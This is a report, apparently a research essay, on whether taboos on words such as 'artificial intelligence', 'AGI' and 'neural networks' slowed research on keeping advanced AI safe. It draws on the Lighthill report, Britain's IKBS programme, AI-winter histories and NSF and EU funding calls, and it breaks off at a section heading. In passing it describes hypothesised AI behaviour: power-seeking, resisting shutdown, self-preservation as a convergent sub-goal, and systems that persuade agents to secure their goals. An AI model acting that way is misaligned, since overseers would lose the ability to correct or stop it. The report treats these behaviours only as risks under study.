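# How vocabulary taboos in machine learning shaped attention to long-term AI risk

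## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

For decades, many scientists working on artificial intelligence (AI) avoided the field's name, and later the names of its more ambitious goals, because using those terms made them look unserious. Some researchers think this habit delayed work on keeping very capable AI systems safe.

David Krueger states something close to this view in *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece New Scientist published in April 2023. Krueger, who had spent ten years in AI research, wanted to explain why so many colleagues dismissed the idea that AI could lead to human extinction. The main reasons, Krueger thought, were "cultural and historical". Several cycles of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on specific tasks instead,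 such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the old worry, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and the worry as science fiction.

The claim about vocabulary is that part of this culture worked through words, and that the words themselves kept people away from the subject. This is narrower than Krueger's claim. Krueger does not mention a forbidden word, so the claim about vocabulary could be false even if Krueger is right.

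### The terms

Most current AI comes from machine learning (ML), in which programs improve from data. "Machine learning" also refers to a research community with its own conferences, of which NeurIPS is among the largest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system that can do most of the mental work people can do, and "human-level AI" is an older phrase for much the same goal. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than the best human minds.

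Researchers disagree about what AGI means, which makes opinion about it hard to measure. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts using a demanding definition: systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP) and deliberately gave no definition, because any choice would have put some respondents off. Instead, they asked respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use the term. Because the surveys handled the definition differently, the same person could easily seem worried in one and relaxed in the other.

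Long-term AI risk is the danger of very large harm from AI systems much more capable than those that exist when someone raises the concern. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* traces public concern back to at least 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking joined the researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell in warning that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This report uses "advanced-system safety" to mean research on keeping such systems under control and acting as humans intend. Alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend, is a large part of it.

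A vocabulary taboo is an informal norm under which a researcher who uses a certain word loses credibility, money or a job, whatever the quality of the work. Reviewers who reject a paper about AGI because it is bad are therefore not enforcing a taboo.

### Four links

For a vocabulary taboo to have held back advanced-system safety, four things have to be true:

1. Using the word cost researchers something.
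2. Researchers avoided the word because of that cost.
3. Avoiding the word reduced the amount of work, and did not merely rename it.
4. The word did the harm, and not disbelief in the idea behind it.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A community might punish a word that hardly anyone in it wanted to use. Researchers might relabel their work, dropping the word but continuing the same project under a more acceptable title. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible will avoid both the word and the work, even if there were no taboo.

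Some invented numbers show how fast the effect can shrink along the way. Take 100 researchers with some interest in advanced-system safety, and suppose that 30 of them avoid the word "AGI" because it would hurt their careers. If 80% of those 30 do the same work under another name, 24 projects survive and six disappear:

$$0.30 \times (1 - 0.80) = 0.06$$

So 6% of the work is lost. Suppose four of those six people had also come to doubt that the problem was real, and would have dropped the work under any title. That leaves two people, or 2%, who dropped it because of the word. Someone who knew only that 30% of researchers avoided the term, and took that as the size of the damage, would overestimate it by a factor of fifteen.

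The result depends heavily on the share of avoiders who relabel their work. If only 20% of them had kept working under another name, the loss before any correction for disbelief would be 24%. Avoidance is probably the easiest of these quantities to document, because people remember which words they did not use, but we can infer very little from it alone about how much work was lost.

The sum also leaves things out, and most of the omissions favour the sceptic. It starts from people who already have an interest, so it misses anyone who would have become interested had the subject been more visible. It counts relabelled work as no loss, though a student looking for the topic may never find it under its new name. It also has no dates, so it doesn't measure delay, which is what most proponents of the claim have in mind. For example, a researcher might drop a project in 2005 that somebody else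 completes in 2015.

### How a word could stop work, and what traces it would leave

The most direct way for a vocabulary taboo to shape attention is through reviewers, funders and hiring committees who turn people down. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called one way scientists do this "boundary-work". They attribute chosen characteristics to science in order to draw a social line that marks some intellectual activities as "non-science". This helps them win authority and resources, or keep rivals from getting them. Gieryn expected the same style of argument between specialties within science, and "science fiction", as Krueger reports its use, looks like a label of this sort.

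One of Gieryn's cases is phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal a person's mental faculties. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, its leading advocate, George Combe, failed to get the university's chair of logic. Phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the School of Arts, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused Combe a phrenological section. Physiological psychology absorbed some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe to the scientific community. The case is relevant to machine learning because it shows that open exclusion leaves written records, and that a field can shut out a name and the people who use it while keeping some of their ideas. Phrenology was also mostly wrong, so exclusion alone does not prove that anything of value was lost.

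If reviewers and funders rejected work on advanced-system safety because of its vocabulary, there should be referee reports that object to the term, calls for proposals that rule it out, and rejection letters. Publication counts might also show manuscripts that circulated for years as technical reports and never reached a major conference. It is hard, though, to tell dislike of the word from dislike of the idea. The cleanest test would be an experiment in which reviewers receive the same proposal in two versions, one about "safe AGI" and one about "reliable autonomous agents". A reviewer who turns down only the first is reacting to the word, while one who turns down both may not believe in the problem or may think the proposal weak. Without such an experiment, the closest historical substitute would be the replies to a researcher who submitted much the same idea in both vocabularies.

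Self-censorship is harder to detect, because a paper that nobody writes has no referee report. The most useful work on it comes from the study of "undone science", a term that *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses for research that scientists leave unfunded, incomplete or generally ignored, but that social movements or civil society groups often identify as worth doing. What one group sees as undone science, another may regard as "negative knowledge", meaning knowledge too dangerous or too unimportant to pursue. Advanced-system safety fits this pattern fairly well, since some outsiders see a gap in the research where many insiders see nothing worth studying.

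Joanna Kempner, one of the paper's six authors, had interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities in 2002 and 2003, in fields from microbiology to sociology, about work they would not do. Some of their reasons involved formal rules, but more often they described unwritten ones, which they had learned when critics attacked their own work or a colleague's and the attack became a warning to others. Some alcohol researchers, for instance, wanted to run trials that taught alcoholics to drink in moderation, but held back because a strong political constituency treated the idea as taboo. The claim about AI likewise requires researchers who believed in the work but did not do it.

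The parallel is limited because Kempner chose the fields to find the range of such experiences, not how common they were, and because the pressure in the examples came largely from activists and other lay groups, whereas in AI it would have come from colleagues. But the interviews do suggest where to look for evidence. A few public rebukes can be enough to steer a whole field, so a shortage of recorded rejections would not show that no taboo existed. Steady budgets would not show this either, since Frickel and colleagues point out that a field's agenda can change through individual decisions even when funding hardly moves. A taboo would leave traces in interviews, diaries and anonymous surveys. In publication counts, self-censorship would appear as a word going out of use with no matching rise in related terms, while a matching rise would suggest relabelling.

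A taboo can also persist in a field when most members do not privately support it. This can happen through pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view but stay silent because each believes that few others share it. Krueger had a similar experience as a newcomer, knowing the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down but assuming that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying. If enough people interpret each other's silence this way, it can continue without anyone enforcing it.

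An unusually specific sign of this mechanism is a gap between what people think and what they guess their colleagues think. Michael and colleagues designed their 2022 survey to find such gaps, partly because early-career researchers may avoid an important topic if they believe that the community does not value it and reviewers will reject work on it. They asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement and then what share of their peers would agree. This method can detect large errors. Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average they guessed that 47% of their peers would agree.

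The survey found nothing comparable on AGI. Some 58% agreed that understanding its development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents' guesses about their peers' answers split in much the same way. This is evidence against pluralistic ignorance about AGI among language researchers in mid-2022, but it is weak evidence about 2005 or even 2015, before large language models had brought the subject back into conversation. The 327 researchers in the analysis were also only about 5% of the target population, and the largest group had heard of the survey through Twitter, where people argued about AGI in public.

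The slowest mechanism affects people who were never under any pressure. If one generation does not teach or write about a subject, the next may not know that it exists. Syllabuses and textbooks would then continue to omit the subject, and surveys would find specialists who cannot recognise its basic terms. Field tested for this in a survey of 111 respondents, about 10% of those invited. In the survey's table of results, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the expectation that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. In the abstract, Field reports that only 21% had heard of the concept, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

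The respondents least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. One would expect this if the subject had dropped out of people's education, but also if people who find a worry implausible do not read about it, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. Some unfamiliarity is also just the result of specialisation, since 41% of respondents had no real familiarity with Markov random fields, an ordinary machine learning topic that was never taboo.

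Another weakness of surveys as evidence here is that their wording may affect who answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take a survey by the research group AI Impacts that included questions on extinction. He was one of about 20,000 researchers invited, and he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If sceptics drop out in this way, the remaining sample will overstate how many researchers were privately worried all along, and therefore how much concern a taboo could have suppressed.

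### What else might explain the neglect

Several other explanations would produce some of the same evidence without any taboo on words. Researchers may have thought AGI too distant to be worth worrying about, as 42% of Field's respondents did. Others may have rejected the danger itself. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, for example, calls extinction through a rogue AI an extremely unlikely scenario that rests on dubious assumptions. Some may have put their effort into harms that AI was already causing. Perhaps there was no good way to study the problem before capable systems existed, and Krueger accepts that no safe experiment can settle whether a given system would kill everyone. Careful people may have found the term "AGI" too vague to use. Researchers also had a personal interest in believing that their own work was harmless. Finally, the words may have become respectable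 only after AI systems improved and the risk began to look real, which is the reverse of the order the claim requires.

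## Which words did researchers avoid after AI funding fell?

The best-documented example of an avoided term is "artificial intelligence" itself, and the order of events in Britain is fairly clear. In 1973 the Science Research Council, which funded university science, published a damning review of AI, and support collapsed. About nine years later, the government was preparing to spend heavily on much the same research, and the planners left "artificial intelligence" out of its title.

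### The Lighthill report

The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, approached James Lighthill about the review in 1971. Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge who did not work on AI. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found an expenses estimate among Lighthill's papers that covered 39 days of work.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Lighthill divided AI research into three categories by its long-term motives. Category A was advanced automation, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Supporters of category B, which Lighthill called both "bridge activity" and "building robots", hoped to unite the other two in a general science of machine intelligence. Lighthill thought that A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had expected, and that B would fail. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he approved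 of AI as a tool in factories, psychology and neurology but was far more dismissive of "pure" research into AI itself.

Donald Michie, who ran the Edinburgh laboratory with the most to lose from this, replied in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990) that category B was what people ordinarily call AI. Yet Agar found that Michie himself had drawn the council a picture very similar to Lighthill's in the mid-1960s, with a question mark on the bridge.

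Lighthill's criticism was of the research, not its vocabulary. Agar traces it to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he would probably have disliked category B under any title. The report did contain some mockery. Lighthill tentatively suggested that men who build robots might be making up for their inability to give birth. In May 1973 the BBC filmed him debating Michie and other AI researchers under the heading "The general purpose robot is a mirage", so the dispute reached people who would never read a research council paper.

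Lighthill's verdict was less independent than it looked. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill initial direction. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, and says the report's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Michie points out that the council's own computing committee had recommended more support for "machine intelligence" in June 1972, before Lighthill's review overtook this advice. Rivalry between university departments also played a part. The historian James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, wrote that AI's publicity and light teaching duties had made enemies in departments with heavy teaching loads.

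British AI research shrank. Michie's robot project, FREDDY, ended in February 1973. His department had listed nearly 80 papers, books and theses for roughly the previous five years. He says that most of the scientists who lost their posts found new ones overseas. Michie was not a neutral witness, but a later evaluation by the consultant Erik Arnold, summarised in *Contemporary Cybernetics* (1989), supports his account of the outcome. Arnold concluded that when Britain came to respond to Japanese competition in the early 1980s, it had very few scientists, and probably only one university department, able to do AI research. He attributed the decline to "various reasons" and did not blame Lighthill alone.

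So the first British episode looks like a real loss of work, and a funder's doubt about the project caused it. The names of the groups that survived aren't evidence that they were disguising AI, because the Edinburgh groups were already using names such as Machine Intelligence, Computational Logic, Theoretical Psychology and Bionics before 1973, when nobody had any reason to hide that they worked on AI.

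### "Intelligent knowledge-based systems"

The revival came through the Alvey Programme, a £350 million collaboration between industry and universities that Britain set up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. One of its main parts was called "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" (IKBS). Luke Georghiou, who worked on the programme's evaluation for seven years, calls that name "a deliberately coined synonym for AI" in *To every thing there is a season* (2018).

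Georghiou and Michie agree that the new name was a way to escape Lighthill's verdict, but they disagree about who chose it. Georghiou credits a group of leading AI academics, whom the programme's director nicknamed the "artificial intelligentsia". Michie blames officials and their academic advisers from outside AI, who he says launched the programme "in scrupulous avoidance" of the old term. In Georghiou's account, researchers relabelled their own work to get it funded. Michie's account is closer to an enforced taboo, because the funders chose the name.

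*Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (Sparck Jones, 1984) gives dates consistent with both accounts. A research council subcommittee proposed an IKBS programme in May 1982, and the Alvey Committee put forward a larger version in September. Georghiou had less at stake than Michie, but he was writing 28 years later.

A paper from the following month, October 1982, suggests that the difficulty was mainly presentation. Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer titled it "Artificial Intelligence research in the UK", and Agar found it in Lighthill's files. It recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had said in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill, so a former supporter of the report was now asking for more AI under its old name, just after the Alvey Committee had put its own plans forward as IKBS. One paper doesn't prove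 much, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that the term was unusable among people who advised on science funding.

The new label was still in public use in 1988, when a defence minister described the Alvey programme to Parliament and listed "intelligent knowledge-based systems" first among its four main areas (Hansard 1988). The minister also named its public funders as the Department of Trade and Industry, the Ministry of Defence and the research council.

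The label wasn't very good. In a report for managers, the Butler Cox Foundation (1983) wrote that "no topic in computing is more confusing to management". Georghiou thinks the label may be one of the most obviously committee-designed terms ever coined. It also did little to hide the connection to AI, since it kept "intelligent" and dropped only "artificial". Its inventors wanted to get away from Lighthill and, according to Georghiou, to put some distance between their work and "expert systems", a looser term then in fashion for programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

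Michie observed that the new name left out machine learning. Planning and search could be justified on the same grounds as operations research, which uses mathematics to improve how organisations run, and logic programming could stand on its own. Michie thought machine learning had no such justification, and that the programme could not easily include it without openly departing from Lighthill's position. Individuals and companies kept some of this work going without government money.

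Georghiou's list of the areas within IKBS fits Michie's account. It includes knowledge-based systems, image understanding and vision, speech and natural language, and logic programming, but not machine learning. Some learning research may have sat inside one of these areas, and Michie advocated learning methods, so he would have felt any neglect strongly. But if he was right, relabelling protects only research that somebody can justify in the new terms. Research on controlling very capable machines makes sense mainly if the field might one day reach its original goal, so it would be among the hardest to relabel.

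The rest of British AI grew during the years when officials avoided the word. Arnold judged the IKBS programme a big success in reviving the subject. Georghiou reports that it strengthened the academic research base, but few companies were willing or able to use the results, and the disappointment contributed to a second downturn.

### What happened outside Britain

Popular histories often treat the Lighthill report as the start of an international "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fell after unmet promises. They usually date this one from 1974 to 1980. Haigh thinks it did not happen, at least not across the field. He counted members of SIGART, the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, a rise of about 180%. The ACM as a whole grew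 by less than 50% over the nine years from 1969.

Haigh found that the term "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in a large collection of English texts through the 1970s. In 1979 researchers founded an independent society and named it the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which suggests that the term did not embarrass them.

These figures measure interest, and joining an interest group takes far less money than running a laboratory. The large American laboratories may well have suffered. They depended on ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and in the early 1970s Congress stopped it from funding research without a direct military use. Haigh argues that the popular story arose because people from those laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so others came to see their bad years as the whole field's. That is a reason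 for caution with any history of avoided words that relies on the recollections of well-known researchers. It also means that any taboo in the 1970s and early 1980s was probably British.

### The collapse of the late 1980s and the substitute names

Companies had spent heavily on expert systems, but in 1987 the market for the specialised computers that many of these systems ran on collapsed. At about the same time, the Pentagon's research agency cut its AI funding sharply. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that investors lost interest in AI start-ups and that developers inside large firms could no longer expect a link to AI to bring them resources and respect. Some of them continued their work under other names. In the 1980s, vendors used the name "expert systems" for programs that applied coded rules, and in the 1990s the same basic idea returned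 as "business logic".

This is a fairly pure case of relabelling. The work continued, customers paid for it, and changing the name did little harm, though Haigh adds that the new term was also part of a wider change in how companies built their software.

Universities changed more slowly. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established AI staff left in large numbers for other parts of computer science. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. By then the community had spread from two general conferences to about a dozen, many of them on a single area such as robots or computer vision.

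In 1995, in the middle of this decline, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world. A tenured professor could evidently put "artificial intelligence" on a book cover. If using the term was risky, it was probably riskiest for people who still needed funding, such as company founders and researchers without tenure.

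In October 2005, the technology reporter John Markoff wrote in the New York Times that at AI's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". This is the best-known statement that people avoided the term, and later writers have often repeated it, but the repetitions aren't independent evidence. Markoff was a journalist looking back, and he didn't specify how many people avoided the term or who they were. His sentence supports the claim that researchers avoided the term more strongly than the claim that using it would have harmed them, since people can be wrong about what their colleagues will think.

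People in business said more specifically that certain terms made it harder to raise money. Alex Castro told The Economist in 2007 that the term "voice recognition" put investors off because they associated it, like "artificial intelligence", with systems that had not worked as promised. In 2006 a Pittsburgh business newspaper reported a belief that the word "robotics" hurt a company's chances of funding.

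The term "voice recognition" in Castro's comparison describes a modest goal, and nobody would call a person a dreamer for wanting a computer to take dictation. But like "artificial intelligence", it was associated with products that had disappointed the people who paid for them. This stigma differs from the one Markoff described. It would fade as soon as the products worked, whereas a suspicion of grand ambitions might not.

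Accounts of this period usually list replacement names for AI, including informatics, knowledge-based systems, computational intelligence, cognitive systems, intelligent agents and machine learning. Some researchers did choose these names to get funding, but several were also in use for other reasons. "Informatics" is an ordinary word for computer science in much of Europe. Russell and Norvig made the intelligent agent the unifying theme of a book with "artificial intelligence" in its title, so "intelligent agent" can hardly have been only a way to avoid saying "AI".

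Some people who now appear in histories of AI never thought of their work as AI. In the 1970s, ARPA classed its speech recognition programme as AI, but IBM did not see the work of its own speech group, led by Fred Jelinek, as AI. Jelinek's group relied on statistics and huge amounts of text instead of rules about language. This was long before the collapse of the late 1980s gave researchers a reason to avoid the term.

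Machine learning is the most important name on the list because it became the name of the community this report examines. The field grew partly out of pattern recognition. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whose work Haigh draws on, argues that pattern recognition had always been a largely distinct research community rather than a branch of AI. Much of the work took place in engineering schools. Its researchers had no need to drop the term "artificial intelligence" because they had never used it for their work.

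The separation was still visible in 2011, when Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference. He invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee and found that few were interested. Haigh thinks specialists in neural networks promoted their work as machine learning partly because of stigma from the AI winter, and partly because a rival school dominated the AI societies, which made these specialists more comfortable elsewhere. Both reasons seem plausible, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Counting every researcher who said "machine learning" when they might have said "AI" would therefore overstate how many chose the term to avoid stigma.

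Researchers in these years seem to have avoided mentioning the field's goal more than its name. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 1991, describing a retreat into specialised subproblems. Brooks was promoting his own alternative, simple robots that learn to cope with their surroundings as insects do, so he had some interest in making the rest of the field look stagnant. He also didn't mention a forbidden word. Still, his remark is close to what Krueger later described, and it suggests how a field could keep its name, courses and textbooks while most of its members stopped asking what would happen if it succeeded.

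### "Neural networks"

The pressure to avoid the term "neural networks" came from inside AI. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Neural networks were part of AI from the beginning. The proposal for the 1956 workshop that launched the name "artificial intelligence" listed "neuron nets" as a topic.

The most famous early network was Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, which he built in the late 1950s with money from the US military. A 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. More layers would remove the limit, but it was unclear how to train such a network, since any of its connections might have caused a wrong answer.

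Minsky belonged to the rival school, which wanted computers to manipulate symbols according to logical rules. That school ran the leading AI laboratories, and neural networks had disappeared from the textbooks by the time AI became a normal part of computer science teaching in the 1980s. Haigh writes that this drove the approach out of most computer science departments, but that it survived.

Researchers' move away from neural networks is hard to call a vocabulary taboo. Minsky and Papert were right about single-layer networks, and people who gave up on the method for that reason were responding to an argument. But textbooks passed on the conclusion without the argument, so a student who learned AI from them in the early 1980s would not have known there was anything to disagree with. Field looked for this slow mechanism in the survey of AI experts, and the record of it is much clearer for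 neural networks than for safety.

Some of the work survived elsewhere, in engineering schools and psychology departments. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart published an article in Nature with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams on back-propagation, a method that works backwards from an error to calculate how much to change each connection. The method solved the training problem that had held up networks with several layers. The following year researchers started the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, then known as NIPS and now as NeurIPS.

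The phrase "neural networks" was fashionable again for a while. When Haigh studied at Manchester in the early 1990s, the professor in charge of the AI group called neural networks the most recent of the field's few "islands of success", apparently unaware that they were more than thirty years old. Russell and Norvig gave them one of the 27 chapters in their textbook. Bell Labs used data from the US Postal Service to train networks to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 NCR built the technology into cheque-reading machines.

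Interest then fell a second time. Machine learning researchers often say that in this period, putting "neural networks" in a paper's title was enough to predict its rejection at NIPS. The story can be traced to a 2003 paper on reading handwriting by Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt of Microsoft Research. They wrote that the NIPS organisers had pointed out in 2000 that the phrase in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while the names of some rival methods correlated positively. They gave no figures and were themselves arguing for neural networks, but they were in a position to know and were writing before the method's success.

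The correlation does not show that reviewers disliked the word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers never look at titles and accept 60% of strong papers and 10% of weak ones. Suppose too that many of the best researchers have moved to newer methods, so that only 20 of every 100 neural network papers are strong, against 50 of every 100 others. The acceptance rates would then be:

$$0.20 \times 0.60 + 0.80 \times 0.10 = 0.20$$

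$$0.50 \times 0.60 + 0.50 \times 0.10 = 0.35$$

The phrase could predict rejection even if nobody had reacted to it. No one seems to have tested this by submitting the same papers under two titles. But once the organisers had said that the phrase predicted rejection, the cause hardly mattered to an author choosing a title. Anyone who heard the remark had a reason to leave the phrase out, and students had a reason to pick another topic.

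In 2012 Yann LeCun, who had worked on the digit reader at Bell Labs, withdrew a paper from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and told one of its organisers that the reviewers were ignorant of his approach or biased against it. He said it had always been a struggle to get papers on "feature learning" accepted at vision conferences. In feature learning, the program works out for itself which aspects of an image are useful, whereas most vision researchers at the time designed these by hand. LeCun was angry and may have judged the reviewers unfairly. But even if he was right, they did not believe in or understand the method itself, so a more tactful title would probably not have changed their minds.

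By then the researchers who had kept going were using new names for their work. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported a programme called "Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception" under Hinton, who had moved to Toronto in the 1980s. The title could pass for brain science and mentions neither AI nor neural networks. Hinton also called the work "deep learning", which refers to the many layers of units between input and output. That name was technically accurate and free of the history attached to "neural networks". Either would have been a good reason to use it, and we cannot tell from the name alone which one mattered.

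It is unclear how long the exclusion delayed back-propagation, which needs a lot of computing power and training data. Both were scarce until the 2000s, whatever anyone called the research. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students took neural networks to Microsoft for a summer project on speech recognition. According to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Haigh quotes, within months they matched a system that the company had been developing for more than a decade. This may mean that the industry had ignored a method that had been ready for years, or that computers had only just become fast enough, and probably both are partly true.

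Doubts about neural networks faded after 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered one called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in pictures. It beat every other entry by a wide margin. Investors rushed to fund the method, and the phrase "neural network" stopped being a handicap.

When funding was scarce, university posts, a modest Canadian programme and companies with practical problems supported neural network research. Bell Labs and NCR wanted machines that could read digits, and Microsoft and Google wanted better speech recognition. A researcher could satisfy any of these backers without claiming that a neural network would one day match a human mind, or even wondering whether it would.

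## Did funders' wording keep long-term safety out of grants?

In the 2000s, the main public funders of AI research in America and Europe published calls for machines with something like human generality. They neither requested nor forbade research on keeping such machines safe. This counts against the claim that ambitious vocabulary had become unusable, because a funder embarrassed by grand goals would presumably have cut them from its calls first.

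### What public programmes invited

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded much of American academic AI research through a programme named Robust Intelligence. The programme was one of three core areas in *Information and Intelligent Systems*, a July 2007 call for proposals under which NSF planned to spend $55 million on up to 155 awards. For Robust Intelligence, NSF described something close to AGI without using the term. It wanted "general, integrated" abilities in perception, communication and reasoning that went beyond any single problem. The systems should cope with new situations about as flexibly as humans and animals do, make plans to achieve general goals, and "evolve and grow in capability and robustness".

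NSF openly used the term "artificial intelligence." Its September 2008 web page *Robust Intelligence (RI)* uses the term three times and lists sixteen topics, from rescue robots and machine translation to models of neurons. None of the topics concerns the safety or control of future systems.

A proposal on long-term safety would have been formally eligible, since NSF described its list of topics as incomplete and the 2007 call encouraged high-risk projects. But the applicant would have competed against specialists in vision, language and robotics, before reviewers who probably came from those fields. No line in the call asked for such work. The applicant could not have relied on the word "robust" either, because in 2007 NSF used it for a machine that copes well with the unexpected, which mostly requires greater capability.

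In the same call, under another core area called Human-Centered Computing, NSF wrote that the design of information technology "must be sensitive to human values and preferences". That area covered people using computers at school, at work and in online communities. An earlier NSF call had replaced a call whose title included "their Societal Implications", and Human-Centered Computing absorbed the old programme on digital society. NSF therefore had separate areas for research on very general machines and on human values, and an applicant interested in whether such machines would act in line with those values would have had to connect the two areas on their own.

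NSF even funded a two-day workshop on "Human Level AI", planned for July 2007 near Boston, at which about 35 experts would draw up a research agenda for systems that perform at human level. According to the award's abstract, such a system would improve all of its own capabilities, persuade other agents, and change its surroundings so as to survive and achieve its goals more easily. Safety researchers worry about several of these abilities because people may find it hard to correct or switch off a system that has them. The abstract presents the abilities only as marks of success and does not mention safety.

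The award shows that established researchers could ask NSF for money to plan human-level AI, in those words, and get it. This complicates the picture from Brooks and Krueger of a field that had stopped talking about its original goal. The abstract includes nothing about what would happen if the researchers succeeded, but it is short, and the participants may have discussed dangers at the meeting.

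The European Union's label was "cognitive systems". According to 3DVisA, a network for scholars who use 3D visualisation, the Union's research programme that began in 2007 combined this category with several others from the previous programme under the heading "Cognitive Systems, Interaction, Robotics". Two calls under that heading had a total budget of €193 million. The Union wanted artificial systems that could pursue general goals largely without supervision, keep working in adverse conditions and adapt to new requirements without being reprogrammed.

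Unlike NSF's list, the European text did mention safety. Applicants were to develop engineering methods that would make systems reliable, flexible, robust, scalable and, where relevant, safe. In a call about robots that handle objects in people's homes, "safe" most obviously meant that the robot should not hurt anyone. A proposal on far more capable systems could have cited that line, but the Union also expected working demonstrators, and researchers could not demonstrate control of machines that did not exist yet. This requirement would have discouraged long-term safety research whatever applicants called it.

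### Awards that used the words

By 2020 NSF would fund a project with "AGI" in its title. The computer scientist Nikhil Krishnaswamy (2020), in *Some Grant News*, gives the title as "A Playground and Proposal for Growing an AGI". The researchers planned to build a simulated infant that would learn by playing with blocks and containers in a virtual world. NSF (2020) awarded Brandeis University $100,000 for the project, partly from the Robust Intelligence programme. The abstract describes long-term "significant benefits to society" from AGI but does not mention risk. The project was one of 25 funded in a special round worth over $6 million, and NSF's news item on the round listed artificial general intelligence first among the topics.

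This was a small, exploratory grant, awarded after the success of deep learning had made AI fashionable again, so it is little evidence of what a young researcher could safely have written in 2005. Taken with the 2007 workshop, though, it makes a general NSF ban on such words unlikely.

A yearly count of NSF awards that mention AGI, human-level AI, alignment or AI safety would be better evidence than two examples, but none seems to have been published. Searching NSF's award database for those terms would give a misleading count unless someone read many of the results, because "alignment", for instance, is also a standard term in genetics and machine translation.

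The nearest thing is the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, an analysis of awards from NSF's computing directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The analysts searched for these terms:

- AI, "Artificial Intelligence"
- "Machine Learning", ML
- "computer vision"
- "Natural language processing", NLP
- "Reinforcement learning", RL

This gave roughly 1,000 awards a year. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, removed the awards unrelated to AI, and sorted the rest by purpose. About 6% of the AI money went to "robustness/safety", with no clear trend over the five years. Interpretability (research on how a model reaches its outputs) and fairness each received about 2%.

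The 6% is probably far more than the share NSF spent on advanced-system safety. The analysts' example of a robustness project stops an image-recognition program from learning misleading patterns, which is useful but need not involve any thought about highly capable systems. The sample is also too small to reveal a modest trend. If safety awards are of average size, 6% of at most 100 awards a year is six or fewer, and a rise from four to eight could easily be chance.

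*One Bad NOFO?* (2025) examines more than 40,000 notices in which American civilian agencies invited grant applications between 2009 and 2024. It found that, in the notices that mention AI, agencies often promoted its use but set only a handful of AI-specific restrictions or criteria for judging proposals. If agencies had been enforcing a taboo through written rules, these notices would probably show some sign of it. But having so few AI-specific criteria also means that agencies rarely asked applicants to think about safety.

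The NSF's public database lists the awards the agency made but not the applications that were rejected or never written. The NSF's 2007 call strongly recommended that anyone planning a large project talk to a programme officer first. An officer who objected to the wording could have ended a project or changed its title, and the database would not show it. Kempner's interviews in other sciences suggest that people do censor their own proposals. The awards are evidence that the words did not disqualify an application, but researchers may still have believed that they would.

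According to a persistent story, researchers coined "machine learning" partly to keep "AI" out of proposals during the AI winters. *AGI Research in HDILab*, from the Human Data Interaction Lab, a university group that now openly studies AGI, repeats the story as hearsay. The history of pattern recognition makes it doubtful that the name originated this way.

### Puerto Rico and the first private money

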